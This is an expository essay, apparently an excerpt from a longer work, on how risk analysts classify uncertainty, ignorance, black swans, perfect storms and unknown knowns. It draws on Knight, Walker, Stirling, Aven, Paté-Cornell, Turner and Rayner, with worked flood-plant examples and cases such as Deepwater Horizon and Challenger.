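The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain where profit comes from in a competitive market. He argued that if firms know the probability of every possible outcome, they can treat their losses as an ordinary cost. Some champagne bottles burst, for example, but the proportion is practically constant, so producers add the loss to the price just as they do wages. A single building owner can't average out fires this way, but an insurer with many customers can. Knight concluded that profit has to come from outcomes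 that nobody can turn into a fixed cost.

Knight distinguishes three ways to arrive at a probability. A mathematician can calculate it for a perfect die. For house fires, an insurer has to count how many buildings burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because there aren't enough similar cases to count. He has to make an estimate, and he also judges how far to trust it. Knight uses "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda* quotes his remark that a measurable uncertainty "is not in effect an uncertainty at all".

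Knight also writes, however, that estimates differ from statistical probabilities only in degree. Nothing is completely unique, so people can always find comparable cases if they are loose enough about what counts as similar. They can also look at how often the manufacturer's earlier judgements were right. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, points out that Knight offered "subjective probability" as another term for uncertainty, and thinks economists who cite Knight to show that some uncertainties have no probabilities should have read further. Cooke is right about the term, but Knight called it meaningless to calculate the manufacturer's chance of error or to work it out from a large number of cases.

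Knight's manufacturer at least knows what he is deciding about. None of the three grounds covers a possibility that nobody has considered.

### The border with ignorance

In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz extended the range by dividing inadequate information into inexactness, unreliability and a "border with ignorance". Analysts can usually express inexactness as a spread around a figure and unreliability as a level of confidence in it, but they have no statistical expression for the border with ignorance. Funtowicz and Ravetz therefore proposed that experts also judge a figure's "pedigree", meaning how it was produced and how well founded it is. Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) note in *Defining Uncertainty* that more research can improve a pedigree and still increase the uncertainty, because it may reveal unexpected complications.

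Brian Wynne, a professor of science studies, distinguished risk, uncertainty and ignorance in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992) and restated these categories in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* (2019). With risk, people know the possible effects and their probabilities. With uncertainty, they may know the effects but not the probabilities. With ignorance, they don't know some of the important effects, so they don't know which questions to ask. Wynne's example is the 1960s assessment of CFCs, a group of industrial gases. The assessors didn't know that the gases would reach the stratosphere or how they would react there, so they overlooked the damage to the ozone layer.

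Wynne's fourth category, indeterminacy, covers situations too complex to control, and knowledge that people stretch beyond the conditions in which it held because they have forgotten those conditions. Tests may show that a floodgate is watertight when shut, but anyone who relies on it in a flood also assumes that the staff will be able to reach the gate and shut it. Indeterminacy can undermine even a precise probability, if that probability holds only under conditions that nobody has checked, so it is not a deeper degree of ignorance.

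### Location, level and nature

Walker and colleagues came from several disciplines, each with a partial vocabulary for uncertainty, and wanted a common one for people who use models to advise on policy. They define uncertainty as any departure from the unattainable ideal of complete determinism, and describe each uncertainty by its location, level and nature.

Location is the part of the model where the uncertainty arises. This may be the context (what the study covers and what question it answers), the structure of the model, the computer program, the inputs or the parameters. Uncertainty from all these places accumulates in the model's outcome. Nature refers to whether the uncertainty is epistemic or comes from variability. Other writers call uncertainty from variability aleatory or ontological. Level is where the uncertainty falls on a scale from determinism to total ignorance.

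An invented chemical plant beside a river, behind a flood wall 5 metres high, can illustrate the levels. The river has been measured for only a few summers, so the analysts use 60 years of rainfall records and a computer model that converts rainfall into river levels. They set the model's parameters with the river measurements.

**Determinism** would require the analysts to state the exact height of the river on every future day. Nobody can do this, so the level only marks one end of the scale.

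**Statistical uncertainty.** Statistics can adequately describe what the analysts don't know. They write that the river has a probability of 0.01 of topping the wall in any one year. If the years are independent, the probability that this happens at least once in 30 years is

1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁰ ≈ 0.26

They can also add a margin of error. If the records are compatible with any yearly probability between 0.004 and 0.02, the 30-year probability lies between 0.11 and 0.45. These estimates assume that the model describes the river reasonably well and that past rainfall is a fair guide to future rainfall. Walker and colleagues advise analysts to give less attention to statistical uncertainty where such assumptions fail.

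Under **scenario uncertainty**, the analysts can describe several outcomes but don't understand the mechanisms well enough to give them probabilities. For example, a town upstream may build on its farmland, which would make rain run off faster. The analysts estimate that the river level with a yearly probability of 0.01 is 5.0 metres if the town builds nothing, 5.3 metres if it builds a little and 5.7 metres if it builds a lot. They can't calculate an expected loss from these levels, but a wall of 5.7 metres would keep the yearly probability of flooding at or below 0.01 in all three scenarios. This plan is robust, meaning it works in a variety of futures. The company could instead choose an adaptive plan and build foundations strong enough to carry a higher wall later.

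**Recognised ignorance.** The analysts know that they don't understand an important relationship, and they have little basis even for scenarios. Water has twice appeared in the plant's basement while the river was low, and nobody knows how it got there. The analysts can write that water enters by an unknown route, that they can't say how much would come in during a flood, and that boreholes might help. The ignorance is reducible if boreholes would reveal the route. But if every flood shifts the gravel under the site and opens new routes, research may never provide an adequate answer. Walker and colleagues call this irreducible ignorance or indeterminacy, using "indeterminacy" more narrowly than Wynne does.

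In **total ignorance**, the analysts don't know that they are missing something. Suppose snow lies in the hills every winter, but the analysts have only summer measurements and never think about it. A warm week could melt the snow and raise the river without any rain, yet their report still gives a yearly flood probability of 0.01.

Walker and colleagues combine the three dimensions in a matrix, with a row for each location and columns for level and nature. Next year's heaviest rainfall belongs in the inputs row, under statistical uncertainty and variability. The water in the basement belongs in the model row, under recognised ignorance and epistemic uncertainty. An input may need entries in several columns, because statistics may describe part of its uncertainty while only scenarios can describe another part. The matrix has no column for total ignorance, and analysts who had never thought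 of snow would have nothing to enter in one.

### Can the levels be ordered?

The overlooked snow is adapted from a remark by Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006). Their paper, *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, is a critique of the scheme and mentions that modellers need to recognise snowmelt when they relate rainfall to runoff. They object to the order of the levels because, if uncertainty is a state of confidence, someone can be certain and wrong. Ignorance is different from low confidence. The analysts who overlooked the snow may be very confident in their figure, which would put them near the top of a scale of confidence but at the bottom of a scale of knowledge.

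Norton and colleagues also find "statistical uncertainty" too crude a category, because statistics is only one way to express how credible a value is. An analyst might give only bounds, saying that the river could reach any height up to 7 metres. Another might sort heights into possible, doubtful and impossible. Their main complaint is that the scheme doesn't link its categories to methods of analysis and may lead people to add uncertainties together when they interact. For example, fast runoff from a newly built-up town could arrive just as water is entering the basement.

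In *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) agree that uncertainties interact and that analysts must study how. But they distinguish this from identifying and communicating uncertainties, which was the purpose of the scheme. They made the definitions broad so that different disciplines could use them. They report that a Dutch environmental agency had built the scheme into guidance that its assessors regularly use. They also admit that when experts used the scheme to describe the risks of genetically modified crops, the experts' opinions varied widely, and it was hard to tell whether they disagreed about the crops or understood the terms differently.

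The reply does not directly address the objection about order. The order can be partly defended if the levels grade what analysts can justifiably write down. At the statistical level, they can write down outcomes and probabilities. At the scenario level, they can justify the outcomes but not the probabilities, and under recognised ignorance they can't justify a list of outcomes either. Total ignorance doesn't fit this order, because a team that has overlooked snow still writes down a probability, and its report looks just like one from a team that really is at the statistical level. If a hydrologist then tells the team about the snow, the team must withdraw its figure and admit that it doesn't know how high meltwater could raise the river. Its new report looks more uncertain, although the team knows more than before.

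### Can anyone report total ignorance?

A team can't report its own total ignorance of a particular hazard, for the reasons that Fine and Fitch gave, but it can warn that something may be missing. A reviewer can report the team's ignorance, and Walker and colleagues want reviewers to fill in the matrix again, since analysts may not realise that their model is incomplete.

Wynne reproduces an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a government biotechnology commission asked whether people could reasonably worry about unknown unknowns in genetically modified plants. The chair of the committee that advised on releasing such plants asked, "Which unknowns?" The questioner replied that nobody could specify them in advance and suggested that the committee attach a warning to its advice. The chair refused, saying that "as scientists, we have to be specific".

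The chair could not have assessed an unspecified hazard, but the questioner had asked only for a warning. Wynne argues that such a warning can be somewhat informative, because people can identify conditions in which ignorance is likely to be greater, such as when a company hurries to make money from immature science. He gives no measurements to support this. The flood analysts could similarly warn that they had seen the river only in summer and that surprises are more likely in other seasons.

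### Deep uncertainty

*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, puts five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. It treats both extremes as limiting cases, so total ignorance is no longer a numbered level as it was in an earlier scale.

At level 1, people admit that they aren't certain but don't measure the uncertainty. They may change a model's parameters slightly to see how the results change. At level 2, they can give probabilities. At level 3, they can only rank possible futures from more to less likely. At level 4, they can list futures but can't rank them, either because they know too little or because the decision makers can't agree on a ranking. Level 5 is recognised ignorance, where people know only that they don't know. "Deep uncertainty" means uncertainty that people can't treat with probabilities, including cases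 where experts can't agree on them.

The scale covers what people want as well as what they know, since the weight each party puts on each outcome may also be uncertain. The 2003 scheme left out these weights because it was written from the modeller's point of view. If the plant's owner and the town disagree about how bad a flooded meadow would be, a better river model won't settle it.

The entry is unclear about level 5, though. It gives the financial crisis that began in 2007 as an example of events that make recognised ignorance more common, but it also says that most people did not expect the global recession. People who never considered such a recession had not recognised their ignorance of it.

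Cooke objects to deep uncertainty more generally, because he thinks people use the term as an excuse for not quantifying. He describes how to obtain a probability by comparing bets. An interviewer asks the flood analyst whether she would rather win $10,000 if the town builds heavily or if a ball drawn from an urn is red. The interviewer then changes the share of red balls until she is indifferent, and that share is her probability. Words such as "likely" can't replace numbers in a longer argument. If a plant has six flood barriers and each has a 0.8 chance of holding, the chance that all six hold could be anything from 0 to 0.8, depending on how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, it is about 0.26. An analyst who has only called each barrier "likely to hold" can't do this calculation.

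Cooke's argument works against an analyst who says she can't rank the scenarios but hasn't tried. It is weaker where people disagree. Cooke accepts that such a probability belongs to one person, and that a group's probabilities may converge only as its members observe more, but the plant may need its wall before they converge.

### Stirling's grid

Andy Stirling, a researcher on science policy, also uses a grid, but its axes differ from Rumsfeld's. One is how much people know about likelihoods, and the other is how much they know about outcomes. He calls the situation risk when both are well understood, uncertainty when only the likelihoods are a problem, ambiguity when only the outcomes are, and ignorance when both are. STEPS Centre's *Uncertainty and incomplete knowledge*, the course page for one of his lectures, uses "incertitude" for all four together.

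Ambiguity includes disagreement about which outcomes matter. The owner and the town may agree that the meadow will probably flood within ten years but disagree about whether that is a serious harm. Stirling's grid doesn't rank ambiguity above or below uncertainty, since each involves a problem that the other need not have. This avoids part of the objection about order.

| Gap in the flood study | Walker and colleagues (2003) | Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel | Stirling |
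|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's heaviest rainfall | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2 | Risk |
| How much the town will build, with the scenarios ranked | Between statistical and scenario uncertainty | Level 3 | Uncertainty |
| How much the town will build, with no ranking | Scenario uncertainty | Level 4 | Uncertainty |
| Whether a flooded meadow is a serious harm | Not covered | Level 4 | Ambiguity |
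| How water gets into the basement | Recognised ignorance | Level 5 | Ignorance |
| Snowmelt that the analysts have never considered | Total ignorance | Limiting case | Ignorance |

Level 4 groups the town's building plans with the quarrel over the meadow, although data might settle the first and only negotiation could settle the second. Stirling's grid separates them and also draws attention to people who present everything as risk. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* warns that risk calculations can give very different answers under different assumptions, so interested parties have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that produce the number they want. The plant's owner, for example, saves money by assuming that the town will build nothing.

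Stirling's grid, however, puts the water in the basement and the snow in the hills in the same cell. The company can hire someone to investigate the basement tomorrow, but it won't hire anyone to study the snow until an outsider mentions it or a flood occurs.

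## Black swans and perfect storms: rival definitions

If snowmelt floods the hypothetical chemical plant, its owner may well call the flood a black swan. The flood would surprise the analysts, who had never considered snow, but any hydrologist could have warned them. Whether the owner is right depends on the definition, and writers on risk have proposed several.

### Taleb's three conditions

Taleb popularized the term with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*. He sets three conditions, which Faulkner and colleagues quote. The event must be an outlier, meaning that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. It must have an extreme impact. And people must explain it afterwards in ways that make it seem predictable.

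Taleb also writes that a black swan must lie "outside our tunnel of possibilities", but he doesn't appear to define the phrase. Faulkner and colleagues take the tunnel to mean a person's subjective space of possibilities. On their reading, a black swan really was possible beforehand, but the person either never imagined it or wrongly judged it impossible.

Rarity alone therefore does not make an event a black swan. The probability of 00 coming up three times in a row on an American roulette wheel is 1 in 54,872, but anyone who knows the wheel regards this as possible. An analyst also cannot put a black swan in Taleb's sense on a hazard list, because an event meets his conditions only after it has caused damage and people have explained it.

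The bird that gave the term its name is itself hard to classify. In 1697 a Dutch party led by Willem de Vlamingh came across black swans in Western Australia. Faulkner and colleagues think Europeans had judged such a bird impossible, since the Roman poet Juvenal had already used it in a simile. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2020) write in *Dragons, black swans and decisions* that the idea had never occurred to anyone in the northern hemisphere. Juvenal's simile counts against their claim, because he must have thought of a black swan to write it.

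For a statistical model, it makes no difference whether people never imagined an event or ruled it out. Statistics Views' *Uncertainty, Statistical Science, and Black Swans* explains that a model implicitly gives an unimagined event a probability of 0, and that the event will not emerge from later calculations. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after a warning sign = odds before × P(sign | hazard) / P(sign | no hazard)

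Suppose a warning sign is 1,000 times as likely to appear when a hazard is developing as when it is not. Analysts who gave the hazard a probability of 1 in 10,000 should raise it to about 1 in 11 when they see the sign. Analysts who gave it a probability of 0 must keep it at 0 until they change their model. Faulkner and colleagues' definition covers only the second group.

### Aven's three types

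Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, defines a black swan as an extreme event that is surprising relative to someone's knowledge and beliefs. He includes three types:

- unknown unknowns, which here means events unknown to everyone, such as a new kind of virus
- unknown knowns, which the analysts have missed but other people know about
- events that the analysts know about but judge so improbable that they do not believe they will happen

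The poisoned water container in the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guide illustrates the last two types. The poison is an unknown known if John never considered it, or if the analysts overlooked a liquid that other specialists know. In another version, the analysts list poisonous liquids that could get into the container but rule out one dangerous form on physical grounds. That liquid appears because the real conditions differ from those they assumed. The association classifies this as an event with negligible probability, although the analysts had considered it impossible.

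Aven's definition therefore covers more events than Faulkner and colleagues' reading of Taleb's. If the analysts had given the liquid a probability of 1 in a million, they would have regarded it as possible, so its appearance would not be a black swan for Faulkner and colleagues. It would still be one for Aven if the analysts did not believe it would happen. Their beliefs are hard to check after an accident because the files usually record only the probability. There is also no agreed point at which a probability becomes negligible, and a chance that one platform's crew can ignore may matter to someone responsible for 100 platforms.

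Until about 1960, people believed that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Each gas has a critical diameter, the smallest size at which a continuous detonation can occur. Tests below that size will never produce one, however often engineers repeat them, so more tests would only have strengthened the mistaken belief. Faulkner and colleagues' reading fits the case easily, since people had considered an explosion and wrongly judged it impossible. Aven's types fit it less well, because the danger was unknown to everyone, yet people had thought of it and dismissed it.

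The types overlap because they depend on both who knew about an event and why the analysis left it out. The association calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 an unknown known, because somebody clearly knew what was coming, but adds that they could also count as an event of negligible probability, because earlier risk analyses had included similar scenarios. The overlap matters in practice because, Aven argues, the types need different measures. An analyst can ask others what they know, but when someone has dismissed a hazard, the analyst has to re-examine the reasons for dismissing it.

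### Deepwater Horizon and the level of detail

In 2010 a blowout, an uncontrolled release from a well, destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The association notes that a blowout is an obvious event to include in any risk analysis of drilling, but it thinks nobody foresaw this combination of failures. The crew misjudged the results of pressure tests and did not notice that fluid was entering the well, although the log data showed it. The diverter system could not direct the gas away from the rig. Finally, the blind shear ram, a valve meant to cut the pipe and close the well in an emergency, failed to seal it.

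The association treats such combinations as an important form of black swan. It says that risk analyses don't detect them, and that analysts who spotted one would normally ignore it because its probability is so low. It describes the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in the same way. An operator started a pump that was undergoing maintenance, the fire-water pump was set to manual because of diving work, two neighbouring installations kept sending oil and gas to the platform, and the firewall was not built to withstand a gas explosion.

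This approach is weak because any accident becomes improbable if it is described in enough detail. A crash on a notoriously dangerous bend would be a black swan if the description included the make of both cars and the song on the radio. The association says that an accident like Deepwater Horizon must surprise the operator, since otherwise nobody could call the operation prudent. By that reasoning, almost every major accident at a responsibly run company is a black swan for it, and the term no longer distinguishes the accidents that a better analysis would have identified.

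A better test would describe the event in just enough detail for someone to act on it. A drilling company can train for, and pay to prevent, a scenario such as "the crew misreads a pressure test and the last valve fails to close", and when Deepwater Horizon is described this way, it looks much less like a black swan.

The association also uses the term "near-miss black swan" for a surprising event that had no extreme consequences but could have had them in slightly different circumstances. Misreading the pressure tests could have been one if the crew had then noticed the fluid in time and closed the well. Taleb's condition of extreme impact excludes such events, although they give a company a chance to learn before anyone is hurt.

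### Perfect storms

The association explains the metaphor of a perfect storm with the film *The Perfect Storm* (2000), about fishermen lost in the Atlantic. A storm from over the United States met a cold front from the north and the remains of a tropical storm from the south. All three kinds of weather occur regularly but rarely coincide.

The association defines a perfect storm as a rare event whose causes experts understand and whose probability they can calculate very precisely. For example, they can say that one storm in 10 will have waves of a certain height and one in 100 will have higher ones. Engineers use such figures to build offshore platforms and accept a very small chance that one wave will be too high. Similarly, experts know fairly precisely how many people will die on the roads in the coming year. The association says one can ignore black swans for practical purposes where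 knowledge is this strong.

Its own example is awkward, though, because the captain in the film decided to ride out the storm without foreseeing how strong it would be. If surprise depends on each person's knowledge, the same storm could be a perfect storm for a meteorologist and a black swan for the captain.

Paté-Cornell (2012), in *On “Black Swans” and “Perfect Storms”*, is less optimistic about statistics. She warns that the sample may be too small and that the system may have changed since the data were collected. A Stanford University news release about her work, *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), describes her perfect storm as a rare conjunction of events, where people have observed both the events and their dependencies before. An analyst can therefore work out the probability of the combination from its parts, without statistics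 on the whole.

The dependences can change the answer a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the three kinds of weather have daily probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01. If they are independent, the chance that all three coincide on a given day is

0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or about once in 274 years. But suppose that all three occur only in the same quarter of the year, when each is four times as likely as its yearly average. The chance on an average day is then

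¼ × 0.08 × 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.00016

or about once in 17 years. An analyst who missed the shared season would think the storm 16 times rarer than it is.

Deepwater Horizon is close to a perfect storm in Paté-Cornell's sense, because engineers knew that crews misread tests and that valves fail, but not in the association's sense, because nobody had precise frequencies for the combination. Human mistakes, like weather conditions, can depend on one another. Paté-Cornell argues that mistakes often stem from how managers train, inform and reward people, so one badly managed crew may well make several. These dependences are harder to observe than a shared storm season, and an analyst may have to judge their strength with little data.

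### Labels as excuses

Paté-Cornell links black swans to epistemic uncertainty and perfect storms to aleatory uncertainty. She notes that a rational decision-maker in the standard theory combines both into a single probability, but that real decision-makers may dislike ambiguity and want to know how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. The two coins discussed earlier show why they might, since the observer assigns both a 0.5 probability of heads but knows far less about one of them.

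The link to epistemic uncertainty does not hold in extreme cases. Paté-Cornell defines a true black swan as an event that people cannot imagine because they have known nothing like it, and to which they cannot assign any probability. She considers these events extremely rare and names the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. More often there are warning signs, such as the appearance of a new flu virus, which health authorities can monitor and respond to quickly.

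She mainly objects that people in industry and government have used both labels as excuses to wait for an accident before managing the risk. According to Claims Journal (2012), her paper gives Deepwater Horizon as a case in which safety measures came only after the disaster. She wants organisations to watch for signals, precursors and near misses, to strengthen their systems, to plan their response and to examine what they reward people for. She has used this approach on anaesthesia accidents, where one mistake can start a chain of events that kills the patient if nobody recognises it quickly. From her analysis, she suggested retraining and recertifying anaesthesiologists.

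### Should the term cover only unknown unknowns?

Haugen and Vinnem (2015), in *Perspectives on risk and the unforeseen*, propose restricting the term "black swan" to unknown unknowns. They argue from cases that Aven's wider definition can mislead people and does not lead to good risk management. Under that definition, a company that carelessly dismissed a well-known hazard and a hospital that faced an entirely new virus have both experienced a black swan.

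Aven kept the wider definition. The association's 2017 guide addresses the worry about excuses by calling it unacceptable to do nothing about an event because it was unthinkable. Under the guide, companies should first ask whether they have done anything to learn more, and then build systems that can cope with surprises. Aven also treats the three types separately in his 2015 article, so he does not recommend the same response to a careless dismissal and a new virus.

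This defence works for people who read the guide and say which type they mean. It does little to stop a chief executive from telling reporters that an accident was a black swan, so Haugen and Vinnem have the stronger case on that point.

Their own definition also has drawbacks. If "unknown unknown" means unknown to everyone, the Australian swans no longer qualify, because the local people had always known about them. The association also expects such events to be less likely in industries with long experience, such as oil and gas, so the term would seldom apply there. It doubts that unknown unknowns always come as a surprise, since people who don't know what to expect may have no expectations to upset. The definition would therefore limit the term to the events least certain to surprise people.

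The restriction also would not settle how people use the words. Sissel Haugdal Jore, writing about risk in Norway, calls a tornado of great magnitude there an "unknown unknown", although such storms strike North America every year. By Aven's definitions, that tornado is at most an unknown known, since a Norwegian analyst may also know of such storms from television.

### Emerging risk

Flage and Aven (2015) say in *Emerging risk* that an activity faces an emerging risk when background knowledge is weak but gives some reason to believe that a new type of event could occur and have severe consequences. The event only has to be new to that activity. They link emerging risks to known unknowns, and black swans to unknown unknowns, unknown knowns and some known knowns (presumably hazards that people know about but dismiss).

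A hazard can move from one group to the other as knowledge changes. While engineers were sure that natural gas could not explode in the open, an open-air explosion would have been a black swan. If a larger test had then produced one unexplained blast, such explosions would have become an emerging risk, because engineers would have had reason to suspect a danger without knowing how much gas it took or how large the blast could be. Further trials could then have made them an ordinary entry on a hazard list.

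Weak knowledge makes it hard to write scenarios for an emerging risk, and perhaps even to define the event. But a company facing an emerging risk, unlike someone facing a black swan, can decide today to pay for the next experiment.

### Swans and dragons

Ale and colleagues call the growing literature on these definitions "cygnology", from the Latin word for swan. They think Taleb began with a pure idea of the black swan, an event that surprised everybody completely, and then weakened it by discussing rare events and misjudged probabilities at length. Other writers later included events that surprised only some people or that analysts had dismissed as too improbable.

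Ale and colleagues describe two harmful results of talk of black swans. First, if a company welds a safety valve shut and the tank bursts, people may treat the welded valve as an explanation found in hindsight, although the designers knew in advance what the valve was for. Taleb's condition that people explain a black swan afterwards makes this mistake easier. Second, managers can plead ignorance and leave the blame with the operator. Ale and colleagues claim that talk of black swans helped bank managers avoid prison after the financial crisis that began in 2007. They cite no legal cases to support this, but they are right that a bank should expect losses if it lends to people who cannot repay.

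Ale and colleagues use the word "dragon" for an event that people have imagined and dismissed as impossible, and that has not yet happened. There are many stories about fire-breathing dragons, but nobody proposes to build a defence against them. Some dismissed stories do come true, however. A film about a serious accident at a nuclear power plant opened in March 1979, 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

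Including every imaginable hazard can also distort a risk analysis. Ale and colleagues recall that risk analysts once gave a mushroom-cloud explosion at a nuclear power plant a probability of one in a billion, in case the scientists who said it was physically impossible were wrong. As plants became safer, this impossible event began to dominate the calculated risk. Stan Kaplan and John Garrick responded in 1981 by including the scenario in their definition of risk, so that an event would count only if somebody could describe a plausible way for it to happen. This rule excludes the mushroom-cloud explosion, but also any real hazard whose mechanism nobody yet understands.

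Ale and colleagues also discuss dragon-kings, a term that Didier Sornette introduced in 2009 for extreme events that don't belong to the same statistical distribution as smaller events of their kind. For example, a financial crash may result from herd buying that drives up prices, and people who understand that process may see the crash coming. Glette-Iversen and Aven wrote in 2021 that how all these concepts are related "still remains unclear".

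### Which disagreements are only verbal?

The table applies each definition to the same examples, all assumed to cause serious harm. "Unknown unknown" here means unknown to everyone.

| Example | Taleb, as read by Faulkner and colleagues | Aven | Paté-Cornell | Haugen and Vinnem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John never considers that the water might be poisoned | Black swan for John | Black swan (unknown known) | Neither term | Not a black swan |
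| The analysts wrongly rule out a poison as impossible | Black swan | Black swan (negligible probability) | Neither term | Not a black swan |
| The analysts give the poison a chance of 1 in a million and ignore it | Not a black swan | Black swan (negligible probability) | Neither term | Not a black swan |
| Gas explodes in the open air before 1960 | Black swan | Black swan, but the type is unclear | Doubtful, since people had imagined it | Depends on whether a shared false belief counts |
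| Deepwater Horizon | Depends on the level of detail | Black swan for the operator | Close to a perfect storm | Not a black swan |
| Three known weather systems meet | Not a black swan | Perfect storm | Perfect storm | Not a black swan |
| A new kind of virus appears | Black swan | Black swan (unknown unknown) | Black swan | Black swan |

Much of the disagreement in the table is only about what to call a black swan. Aven can call the poisoned water one while Haugen and Vinnem refuse to, and both sides can still agree that John should have asked around. A definition can't settle whether the term encourages excuses, because that depends on how people behave.

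Aven's disagreement with Faulkner and colleagues is substantive when analysts give the poison a 1 in a million chance. Those analysts can raise their estimate when a warning sign appears, but analysts who have ruled the poison out have to change their model first. Aven's type for negligible probabilities includes both cases, and a safety manager would do better to separate them.

The association and Paté-Cornell also disagree substantively about probability. The association says that probability is the wrong tool for all three of Aven's types, because analysts cannot assign one to an event they don't know about, and they have already decided to disregard the events they consider negligible. Paté-Cornell would calculate a probability for a rare combination even without statistics on the whole system. Her approach is more useful for Deepwater Horizon, since an analyst could have listed the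 failures and asked what might cause several of them at once, but it cannot produce a probability for a virus that nobody has imagined.

Ale and colleagues believe that nothing can be done about unknown unknowns, while the association recommends resilience, the ability to absorb even events that nobody has thought of. The association compares a resilient company to a lecturer who can handle unexpected questions. The lecturer can practise in front of a trial audience without knowing what the real one will ask, although she may still have a weak point that nobody in the trial asks about.

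## Unknown knowns: hazards that someone knew about

A local well driller had hit the clay under the tailings dam, but the designers had never considered it. The clay is an unknown known in Aven's sense, which the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association describes as "known to some, unknown to others". The person who knows about such a hazard may work for another company or in the same office.

### Four meanings of one term

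Others use the term differently. Žižek used it for beliefs and practices that people disown, such as those behind the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq. Rumsfeld gave two further meanings in *The Unknown Known*, Errol Morris's 2013 documentary about him. Early in the film he defines unknown knowns as things "you think you know, that it turns out you did not", but near the end he defines them as things you know without realizing it. When Morris showed him the contradiction, Rumsfeld suggested that his earlier definition was wrong.

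Each meaning calls for a different method. Suppose a pipe joint in a chemical plant is unsafe. If a mechanic knows this but has never told the analysts, they can ask him. If he tightens the joint by feel before every start-up but has never thought of this as a precaution, he won't mention it when asked about hazards, so an analyst has to watch him work. If everyone knows that the inspectors skip the joint and sign the form anyway, asking them again will probably produce another signature, so the analyst would do better to collect anonymous reports or have an outsider check the joint.

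If the mechanic believes that the joint is sound, nobody knows about the hazard. Asking him would only reveal his false belief, so the plant needs a pressure test. Rumsfeld's first meaning therefore belongs with the Comet's fatigue life, and analysts who called it an unknown known would end up consulting people who are wrong. Hazard analysis can use the other three meanings, though it can act most directly on Aven's.

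### Turner on the years before a disaster

The sociologist Barry Turner studied official reports on British accidents for his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He found that a disaster usually has an incubation period, often years long, during which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. He gave several reasons why people with access to the warnings fail to act on them.

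Sometimes different people each hold part of the information about a hazard. In January 1968 an express train hit a road transporter on an automatic level crossing at Hixon in Staffordshire and killed 11 people. The transporter was carrying a 120-ton transformer and needed about a minute to clear the crossing, but the warning lights started only 24 seconds before the train arrived. Railway engineers knew the warning time, and the haulage firm knew how slowly its vehicles moved. The firm had written to the railway after an earlier near miss at another crossing, but received an unhelpful reply.

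People can also misread a warning. At Aberfan in Wales, a colliery waste tip slid onto a school and nearby houses in October 1966, killing 144 people. Residents had worried about the tips for years, but some blamed the very fine waste the colliery was dumping there. Once the colliery stopped dumping it, they thought the problem was solved, though the tip remained above the village. Turner calls this kind of distraction a decoy.

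Other warnings reach the right people, who discount them. Experts may assume they understand a danger better than the outsiders who complain about it, and people are generally reluctant to fear the worst. Asking more widely would help little here, because the right people have already heard the complaint.

Every report Turner read followed a disaster. Many organisations with scattered information and ignored complaints never have one, and he did not study a comparable set of them. His account explains how warnings fail, but an analyst can't use it to estimate how often similar warnings lead to accidents.

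### Rayner's uncomfortable knowledge

Steve Rayner, an anthropologist who worked on science and environmental policy, added a motive in *Uncomfortable Knowledge* (2012). An organisation needs a simplified and consistent picture of the world in order to act, so its members have to leave out much of what is known. Knowledge becomes uncomfortable when it contradicts that picture or threatens arrangements that depend on it. Rayner describes four ways in which organisations keep such knowledge out:

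- Denial: they refuse to acknowledge the information, even when outsiders bring it to them.
- Dismissal: they acknowledge that it exists but reject it as faulty or irrelevant.
- Diversion: they set up some activity that draws attention away from it.
- Displacement: they manage a substitute for the problem, such as a computer model, and neglect the problem itself.

Suppose a maintenance crew reports that a plant's alarms are unreliable. Managers who won't read the report are in denial, and those who say the crew lacks the training to judge are dismissing it. A new committee on "alarm culture" may be a diversion. If the managers set a target for closing alarm tickets and track the tickets rather than the alarms, they have displaced the problem. Displacement is probably the hardest of the four responses to notice, because people are working hard and their figures may improve.

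Rayner calls the strategies implicit and doesn't assume that anyone is lying. The managers may sincerely regard the committee as a solution. But his account implies that better communication has limits. A shared database might have brought the two halves of the Hixon problem together, whereas an organisation that finds a fact threatening can leave it in the database unread.

### Challenger: what reached the launch decision

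The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Hot gas escaped through a joint in the right-hand booster after the rings failed to seal it.

Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. In January 1985 a booster joint leaked badly on the coldest launch so far, when the seals were at about 53°F (12°C). That July Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned his managers in writing that a joint failure could kill people. The temperature forecast for Challenger's launch was far below 53°F.

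On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F in a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Marshall's managers challenged the reasoning, partly because gas had also leaked past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended launching.

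| Group | What they knew that night | What they told the people above them |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's seal engineers | Cold rubber seals more slowly, and the coldest launch had leaked badly. They could not say at what temperature a joint would fail. | They advised against launching. |
| Thiokol's managers | Their engineers still objected. | They signed a recommendation to launch. |
| Marshall's booster managers | Thiokol had first advised against launching. | They did not mention the dispute to the senior launch officials. |
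| Senior launch officials | There was ice on the launch pad, but they knew nothing of the teleconference. | They approved the launch. |

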